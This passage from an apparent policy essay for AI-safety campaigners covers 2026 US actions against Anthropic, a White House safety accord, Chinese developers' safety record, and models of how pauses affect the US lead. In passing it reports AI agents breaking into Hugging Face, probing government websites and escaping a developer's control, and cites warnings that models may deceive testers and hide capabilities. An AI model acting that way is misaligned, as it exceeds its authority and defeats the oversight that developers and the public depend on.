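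On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. The same day Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk". The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. OpenAI took the military work, which set off the QuitGPT boycott.

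Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold military contracts, so a ban that broad could have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers of computing power. The letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

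Anthropic's business survived this comfortably. Some defence contractors dropped Claude while others waited, and Anthropic argued that the retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. But the contract was worth at most $200 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate that February, and by May the run rate had risen to more than $47 billion. The $5 billion in the table above is therefore probably too high for the punishment Anthropic received, but not for the one Hegseth first threatened. A developer with more federal business, or with no surge of sympathetic customers, might fare worse.

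### The June restrictions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group working on cyberdefence and infrastructure. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Because of the order, Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone.

Officials feared that foreigners could "jailbreak" the models by finding prompts that get around their safeguards. They wanted safeguards that nobody could defeat before any new release, but a number of experts doubted this was possible, according to *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the government had kept a developer's best models off the market for 18 days. That is longer than the release delay priced earlier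 at $1.3 billion.

Some Anthropic employees believed the administration was trying to damage the company, and OpenAI employees defended Anthropic. Officials also had a plausible security reason for the order. Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up voluntary government testing of frontier models, and Anthropic welcomed the testing as a way of strengthening "America's leadership in AI" (Fortune 2026). The administration had punished Anthropic in March for limiting how the military could use its models, and in June it restricted the company for not securing them well enough.

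### Why the courts disagreed

The Pentagon had applied its label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

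The difference lay mostly in motive. The first law, as Lin read it, requires a company to have acted with bad intent. The appeals court held that the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only a reasonable concern about risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

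Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Every developer trains its own models, and every leading model refuses some requests, so under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could probably exclude any developer whose limits it found inconvenient.

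Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, raised that objection on 20 October. They wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. Campaigners want developers to be frank about those dangers, but opponents can use such statements against a company in court.

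On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three examples in eight years are weak evidence for that prediction. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

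Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated the accusation on television the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He complained that the company barred its software from battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Any fall in the share price was short-lived.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The possible consequences it listed include investigations, harsher enforcement than rivals face, and worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists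 93 pages of risks*, but Anthropic is one of the few that can cite a court ruling that officials have already retaliated.

### What Washington punished and what it accepted

| What the developer did in 2026 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic refused two military uses | Banned it from federal work and labelled it a supply chain risk |
| OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon | Gave it a place on the classified network |
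| Anthropic released models that officials thought people could jailbreak | Restricted them for 18 days |
| OpenAI paused part of its training in August | Added ChatGPT to the Pentagon's internal platform about two weeks later |
| Six companies promised audits and internal controls | Hosted the signing at the White House |

National importance protected developers that supplied what officials wanted, but it did not protect Anthropic, even though the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. OpenAI may face the same pressure, since leaked papers suggest the Pentagon wanted a system from OpenAI that refused fewer requests (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*).

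A campaign against military uses should therefore expect government opposition. A campaign for testing or better security may find officials on its side. The only evidence on pauses is one short stoppage that OpenAI chose for itself. A long one forced by protesters might provoke a different response.

### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow Chemical made Saran Wrap, a plastic food wrap in millions of American kitchens. In 1965 it also began making napalm, a sticky, jellied fuel, for the American military in Vietnam. Napalm made up only about 0.5% of Dow's sales, but from 1966 it made the company a target. Protesters called for a boycott of Saran Wrap and confronted Dow's recruiters at universities. In October 1967 police with clubs cleared a sit-in against Dow at the University of Wisconsin, and dozens of people were hurt. A week later Harvard students trapped a Dow recruiter in a room for hours.

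Dow's managers said the company supplied the Defense Department but did not make its policy, and that supporting American soldiers was good citizenship. They kept the contract even though giving it up would have cost little money, and total sales continued to grow. If the managers were sincere, this is another case in which the people in charge saw giving in to a demand they thought wrong as a large loss in itself.

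In 1969 Dow lost the napalm contract to a lower bidder, American Electric. Dow may have bid high on purpose to escape the protests, but outsiders could not tell. The military still got napalm, because it needed only one willing supplier. The Pentagon was in the same position when OpenAI replaced Anthropic.

The protests changed shareholder law more than they changed the war. A group of doctors, the Medical Committee for Human Rights, owned a few Dow shares and wanted shareholders to vote on selling napalm only to buyers who promised not to use it on people. Dow refused to hold the vote, and the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed the refusal. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit, the same court that later ruled on Anthropic, sided with the doctors. Dow held the vote in 1971, and the proposal won less than 3% of it. But the ruling helped open company ballots to social questions, including the proposals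 on AI at Apple and Meta. Dow's reputation suffered for longer than its sales, and in the 1980s it was still running advertisements to improve its image.

### The case for putting national security first

The national-security argument deserves a serious answer because AI already affects national power. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a country defend its networks or attack another country's. American campaigners can press American companies but have little influence over Chinese ones. If the American lead is small, a campaign that slows only the companies it can reach may give the advantage to China, whose government permits no such campaigns. Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a pause.

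Another argument concerns democratic accountability. Voters choose the officials who direct the armed forces, and courts and Congress can check them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives or the activists who pressure them. If a supplier can block the use of its software in the middle of an operation, soldiers may die because of a company's terms of use. The next company to claim this veto may have worse judgement than Anthropic. On this view, people who object to autonomous weapons should persuade Congress to ban them.

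Campaigners can accept much of this and still dispute its conclusion. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did within hours in February, but it does not justify trying to ruin the supplier that refused, which Hegseth's first announcement came close to doing.

The argument about China assumes that faster development makes the United States safer. The incidents of 2026 count against that, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and probed American government websites. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a model which might refuse an order is a security risk. A model that goes beyond its orders is surely a risk too, so campaigners who ask for better control of AI agents can use the Pentagon's reasoning. That reasoning gives much less support to a general slowdown, because an official worried about unreliable agents may want developers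 to fix them faster.

Public opinion also gives campaigners some support. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But people worried about electricity bills may not care about safety testing. Gallup asked about safety more directly in 2025. About four in five Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and a similar share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A campaign that makes people choose between safety rules and an American lead will probably lose some of its supporters.

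### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the administration accepted part of the campaigners' case when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). After that, a company could hardly argue that bringing in outside auditors would help China.

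No court can enforce the accord, though the White House has considered making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
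| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Washington has thus supplied two of the things a conditional pause would need, a list of names and a set of dates, but not an independent auditor, because each company hires its own. The dates don't require the companies to slow down, but from 1 January campaigners can ask each of the six whom it has hired and what the auditor is free to publish.

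## Check what happens if Chinese developers do not follow

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. A campaign that wins more than the accord did will probably win it from the same few companies, which invites an objection about unilateral restraint, meaning that a developer slows down or accepts limits while its rivals do not. The objection rests on three premises:

1. Western campaigns cannot make Chinese developers change.
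2. If only Western developers hold back, Chinese developers will catch up.
3. The world is less safe once they have.

Together they imply that a successful campaign would do harm. If any one of them fails, that conclusion does not follow.

### Where a campaign could get a grip

*Red Lines* (2026), an American policy paper, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Most release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Businesses that run these models themselves pay the developer nothing, so the developer loses no revenue if they stop.

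Foreign businesses that use Chinese models are still the most obvious means of putting pressure on Chinese developers. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Campaigners could press Airbnb about its supplier as they once pressed McDonald's about eggs. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, Alibaba would lose a well-known customer, but probably little money.

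American cloud companies such as Together and Fireworks also run Chinese models for paying customers. They can watch for misuse and ban users, so campaigners could ask them to do both. But a determined attacker can run the same model on private machines, where nobody monitors its use.

A stock-market listing gives foreign investors some influence over a developer. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July, and its 2025 revenue was $105 million. At about 620 times revenue, its share price depends almost entirely on expected future revenue, so a boycott of its current products would hardly matter to shareholders. Z.ai also plans to list in Shanghai, where foreigners hold few shares.

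Scientists have better access to Chinese officials than campaigners do. In July 2025, leading Chinese and foreign researchers signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines on AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the conference where they met, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. Such meetings can change what officials believe, but the participants cannot threaten companies with lost sales.

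Chinese regulators could make every developer in the country change at once. A foreign group that publicly shamed them would probably make them less willing to act, so the group has to work through scientists and its own government.

Little independent campaigning is possible in China. Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have had to register with the police or file for permission before working there. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, publishes its own safety tests and helps laboratories write policies, but it does not campaign against companies. State television does expose corporate misconduct in a consumer-rights programme every 15 March, and many of the companies apologise within hours, but the state chooses the targets.

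### What Western campaigns have won in China

Labour campaigners won their best-known concession through a Western customer. In 2012, after suicides and critical reporting about the Chinese factories of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, Apple brought in the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring group. The association surveyed about 35,000 workers at three plants and found that many worked longer than Chinese law allowed. Foxconn promised to keep within the legal limit of 49 hours a week by July 2013. It made most of the improvements it had promised, but in its last report the association found that workers were still exceeding 49 hours.

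Greenpeace came closer to influencing a Chinese brand directly. Its 2011 Detox campaign traced pollution in Chinese rivers to factories that supplied clothing companies. Puma, Nike and Adidas promised to eliminate hazardous chemicals from their supply chains, and Li-Ning, a Chinese sportswear company that sells mostly in China, followed them. By 2013 Greenpeace listed Li-Ning as a greenwasher, along with Nike and Adidas.

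The dispute over Xinjiang cotton shows how the same approach can fail. In March 2021 Chinese online shops removed H&M's products because the Swedish retailer had expressed concern about reports of forced labour in the region. Foreign criticism had made where companies bought cotton a test of loyalty to China, and Anta, a Chinese sportswear brand, responded by leaving the Better Cotton Initiative, an international standards group.

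The egg campaigns also have a discouraging record in Asia, where IHG's hotels in Greater China had made no progress. An AI developer is harder to pressure than Foxconn was, because it has no customer as important to it as Apple was to Foxconn. The Detox case suggests that a Chinese developer might copy a technical safety practice that its foreign competitors had already adopted, especially if nobody presented it as a Western demand.

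### What Chinese developers have promised and what the rules require

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not kept them. The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework was one that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, wrote with Concordia AI in 2025.

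Chinese law is stricter than American law about what a chatbot may tell the public. Since 2023 companies have had to assess and register public-facing services, and the tests concentrate on political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules require much less on frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that they do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

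Chinese officials are paying more attention to the subject. On 14 September 2026, a standards committee published a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that models may acquire resources without permission, deceive their testers and hide what they can do, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). These concerns are similar to those at Anthropic or METR, but the framework only offers guidance.

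American law would not make Chinese developers follow. Z.ai, for example, was well below both thresholds in California's SB 53. Its 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the minimum, and Epoch AI estimates that training its GLM-4.7 model took less than a twentieth of the minimum computing power.

### What outsiders found when they checked

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The percentage is lower because SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not apply a flagship's results to its variants. Companies may also test without publishing, so the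 study measures only what outsiders could verify, which is the information campaigners need.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index gave DeepSeek an F and put all three Chinese developers it assessed in the bottom half. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and not answering lowers a grade that depends partly on disclosure. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) reported that xAI and the French developer Mistral also received an F. If the concern is that the least careful company sets the pace, that company could be xAI, in California, rather than a Chinese developer.

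Tests of the models are better evidence than grades. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not refuse this kind of cyber work either. Even a good refusal rate means little for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards after downloading it.

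Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that a Chinese developer might follow a Western example. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying it needed about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen safeguards. It reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (The Standard, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*). Z.ai's wording echoed that of Anthropic, which had limited access to its Mythos model in April.

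No campaign had demanded the delay, which also served as advertising because it suggested the model was powerful enough to be dangerous. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August under a more restrictive licence than usual (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Two months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A closed developer could have blocked such requests, but Z.ai could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

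### How far behind they are

Estimates of the gap differ by a factor of two, depending on what the testers measure and what they count as catching up.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, all-round ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, with a stricter test of catching up | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, all-round ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
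| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking ability, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all-round ability, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all-round ability, April 2026 | About 8 months |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap is generous to open models, because Epoch counts an open model as matching an older closed model unless the closed model is clearly better after allowing for error in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

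In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on short, narrow exercises, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a whole network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese developers seem to be catching up in this area.

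Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). This much-quoted figure does not show how many months the gap would take to close, and the gap can look small because scores bunch together on tests where every leading model does well.

The real gap may be larger than any of these estimates. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best systems.

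### How long a leader could wait

Suppose the leading developers all stopped improving their models tomorrow. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the follower keeps improving at that speed whatever the leaders do, the time T it needs to close a gap G at speed v is

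T = G ÷ v = 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years

or about seven months. Epoch's margin of error for the gap, 7 to 11 points, gives six to nine months. A two-week stop would use up only half a point of the lead.

That calculation treats the follower as independent, but Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. One method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models more than 150 million times, according to Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. Followers also copy published research and can see from a rival's product which ideas are worth trying.

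A follower that depends on the leader slows down as it gets closer, because less remains to copy. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that comes from learning from the leader when the gap is 8 points, and suppose that this part shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops, the follower's waiting time becomes

T = (G ÷ v) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ s

Nobody has measured s, so the table covers the whole range. The last column assumes that the leaders keep working at half their usual speed.

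| Share learned from the leader (s) | Leaders stop: follower draws level after | Lead left after a six-month stop | Leaders work at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 months | 1.0 points | Level after 14 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 1.7 points | Level after 19 months |
| 50% | 9½ months | 2.3 points | Lead keeps shrinking but never quite disappears |
| 75% | 13 months | 2.9 points | Lead settles at 2.7 points |
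| 100% | Never | 3.3 points | Lead settles at 4 points |

If the leading developers stop completely, a follower's dependence on them makes only a modest difference, because the follower can keep learning from the models that already exist. Dependence matters far more if the leaders only slow down. A follower that gets half or more of its progress from them then never overtakes, because its source of new ideas slows too. The objection that Chinese developers would overtake is therefore much weaker against a campaign for a slower pace than against a campaign for a long halt.

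An American company that stops alone faces a more immediate threat from its American rivals than from China. In late April 2026 OpenAI had the highest score on Epoch's list, at 159.4. If it alone had stopped then and everyone else had kept improving by 14 points a year, Google would have caught up in a little over two months, Anthropic in under three, Meta in under four, and Moonshot AI, the leading Chinese developer on the list, in almost seven. The differences among the American companies are smaller than the uncertainty in their scores, but the order fits the executives' habit of watching one another first.

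Export controls slow the follower's own work, so it takes longer to catch up. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but no more advanced one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened its limits on 16 November 2026, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If the controls cut an independent follower's speed by a quarter, it would need nine months to close the gap instead of seven. The opposing argument, which Trump has acknowledged, is that China will make the chips itself if America won't sell them.

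### Whether a smaller lead is more dangerous

If Chinese developers work independently, an American pause does not make a dangerous Chinese model arrive any sooner, but it does shorten the time during which defenders have a better one.

AISI calls this preparation time. Companies with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before an open-weight model with similar skills reaches everyone, including criminals. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability lies 8 points above today's frontier. The same assumptions give these dates, in months from now:

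| | Leaders reach it | Open-weight follower reaches it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 7 | 14 | 7 months |
| Six-month pause, independent follower | 13 | 14 | 1 month |
| Six-month pause, follower learns half from leaders | 13 | 18 | 5 months |

If Chinese developers make progress independently of the leading developers, the pause removes nearly all of defenders' head start and does not delay the dangerous model. If they learn half of what they know from the leaders, the ability becomes public four months later and the head start shrinks by two months. Whether the pause makes the world safer then depends on whether society would use the four extra months better than defenders would have used the two they lose.

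This covers only misuse. A pause also reduces the chance that an American developer's own agents escape its control, as OpenAI's did in July. But a country whose rival has equally good AI may lose military advantages that the table leaves out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. His argument is strongest against a long halt if Chinese developers can advance independently, and their weak safeguards strengthen it. By the same arithmetic, a two-week stop would shorten the defenders' head start by at most two weeks.

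### Demands that survive the objection

Many demands do not slow a developer down, so the objection does not apply to them. Whatever DeepSeek does, OpenAI can let evaluators talk freely to its staff, publish incident reports, and keep its chatbot from giving dangerous advice to teenagers.

Better security might even widen the lead. Suppose half of a follower's progress comes from the leaders, and tighter controls on theft and distillation halved that part. If the leaders kept their pace, the gap would eventually grow from 8 points to 16. Real controls would probably achieve less, since they cannot hide published research or stop people from reading a chatbot's answers. Still, officials who worry about China have reason to support this demand, and their support would help campaigners because it is one of the more expensive demands.

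A campaign could demand a pause that lets developers resume once any outside model comes within 3 points of theirs on Epoch's index. With an 8-point lead over an independent follower, the pause could last about four months. Anthropic's current policy works roughly this way when the company is clearly ahead, because it promises to delay only until it loses a significant lead. But an index of public tests is a crude trigger, and a developer eager to resume would have an incentive to cite the most alarming score.

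A conditional commitment could also name Chinese developers, as with the list of companies for a joint pause, but someone would have to check that they had stopped. Outsiders can download and test a finished open-weight model, as CAISI did, but they cannot learn from it whether its developer is training another. Checking that would need access to laboratories or data centres, which only the Chinese government could grant to foreigners.

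### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments opened a dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

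Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American campaigners already ask for pre-release testing, and it is the subject on which Chinese developers publish least.

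Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. The accounts that followed differ in what they promise:

| Who described it | What the two leaders agreed |
|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Greater cooperation on AI |
| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reporting Xi's remarks | No agreement as such: Xi urged both countries to keep AI "under human control" |
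| Bessent, 20 November | People must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI |
| Trump, 20 November | "Joint guardrails" on AI |

Bessent's version extends a 2024 promise by Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's version is a change for him, since he had argued that regulation would help China. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. None of the four statements requires a developer in either country to test a model, delay one or keep its weights private.

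Turning the talks into rules will be slow even if both leaders want it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China about reducing risk. China also divides this work among many ministries and agencies. The chip dispute was still getting worse in October 2026, and by late November China was threatening countermeasures.

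The incident channel could be useful sooner, because it requires only a list of contacts and agreement on which incidents are serious. Campaigners in the United States can ask their government whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify, and whether developers must report one in time for the warning to help. They can also ask American officials to raise with Beijing the open-weight release of models with strong hacking skills, because Z.ai's two-week delay gives Beijing a domestic example to build on. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

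## Compare the company's conduct with its safety promises

Until Washington and Beijing agree on rules, campaigners will often have to hold developers to their own promises. Campaigners need only a written promise and evidence that the company broke it, so they can act without a new law or foreign cooperation.

The method works best against companies that present themselves as careful. A bank cannot watch Anthropic train Claude, so it relies partly on what Anthropic tells it about testing and security. If one of those statements proves false, the bank has reason to doubt the others. A developer that never claimed to be careful would lose less trust over the same evidence.

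### What research on hypocrisy finds

In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) gave people a fictional retailer's promise to behave responsibly and a report that it had done the opposite. Participants thought the retailer was more hypocritical when the promise came before the report than when it came after. In another experiment, a message that prepared people for possible failings reduced the harm to the company's image.

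Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) found a similar reaction to individuals in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* Participants disliked people who condemned an act and secretly committed it even more than people who simply lied about their own conduct. They did not hold the inconsistency against people who condemned the act but admitted doing it. The false impression seems to anger people more than the gap between words and deeds.

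Ioannou, Kassinis and Papagiannakis compared the environmental promises of about 200 large American companies with what the companies carried out. Customers of companies that fell short were about 1.3% less satisfied on a standard index, and a reputation for good products softened the effect. This is closer to evidence of how many customers a real company would lose than people's opinions of invented companies and characters. If Anthropic lost a similar share of its revenue, it would lose about $0.9 billion a year, though this probably overstates the loss because dissatisfied customers often stay. Avoiding that loss would justify the expense of hosting outside testers many times over, but not the expense of a two-week pause in training.

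A reputation can protect a company or expose it, depending on what goes wrong. Janney and Gove (2011) studied companies that had secretly backdated their executives' stock options to days when the share price was low. Investors were more forgiving of companies known for social responsibility in general, but harsher on those known for good corporate governance, which the backdating contradicted. By the same logic, Anthropic's refusal of surveillance work might help it through a privacy scandal but not after a safety failure.

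Volkswagen is the extreme case. It was advertising "clean diesel" cars in America when regulators revealed in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests, and its shares lost about a third of their value within days. Much of that drop reflected expected fines. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated that the other German carmakers also lost about 105,000 American sales, worth $5.2 billion, mostly because buyers trusted German cars less. AI developers may likewise lose trust when a rival breaks its promises, which gives them a reason to want rivals to be honest.

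### What auditors found

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more followed over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. They then searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence.

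The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no published proof that a company had acted, though it may have done so. A company might have good reason not to publish how it guards its weights. Some of the companies barely develop models and had few weights to guard. The scores also leave out xAI, the developer that promised least, because it never signed.

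Nobody has repeated the audit, so it is hard to say whether it led any company to improve. Wang and colleagues asked that future commitments be precise and that companies report within months on what they had done.

Google faced a narrower accusation. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report. Three weeks later it published a short model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, but critics said the card contained too little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the protest group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about how it assesses risk. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had labelled the March release experimental, and the Seoul text did not specify whether experimental releases were covered or how soon a report had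 to follow.

Google published a fuller report in June, so the August letter cannot have prompted it, though the complaints in April may have. That November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and published a report on its dangerous capabilities in the same month. By then California had passed SB 53, which from January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so Google would soon have had to do this anyway.

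The Future of Life Institute's safety index is the audit that comes back. Its early grades for the five leading American developers were:

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Every grade rose over the first year. Meta's rose after it published its first safety framework in February 2025. But publishing a document can raise a grade without making a model safer. The institute also changes some of its questions and reviewers between editions, so a half-grade change may mean little. In the latest edition, in July 2026, xAI received an F, lower than its grade in any of the first three.

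The best evidence that an audit can change an AI product comes from face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' programs often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Months later, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
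|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

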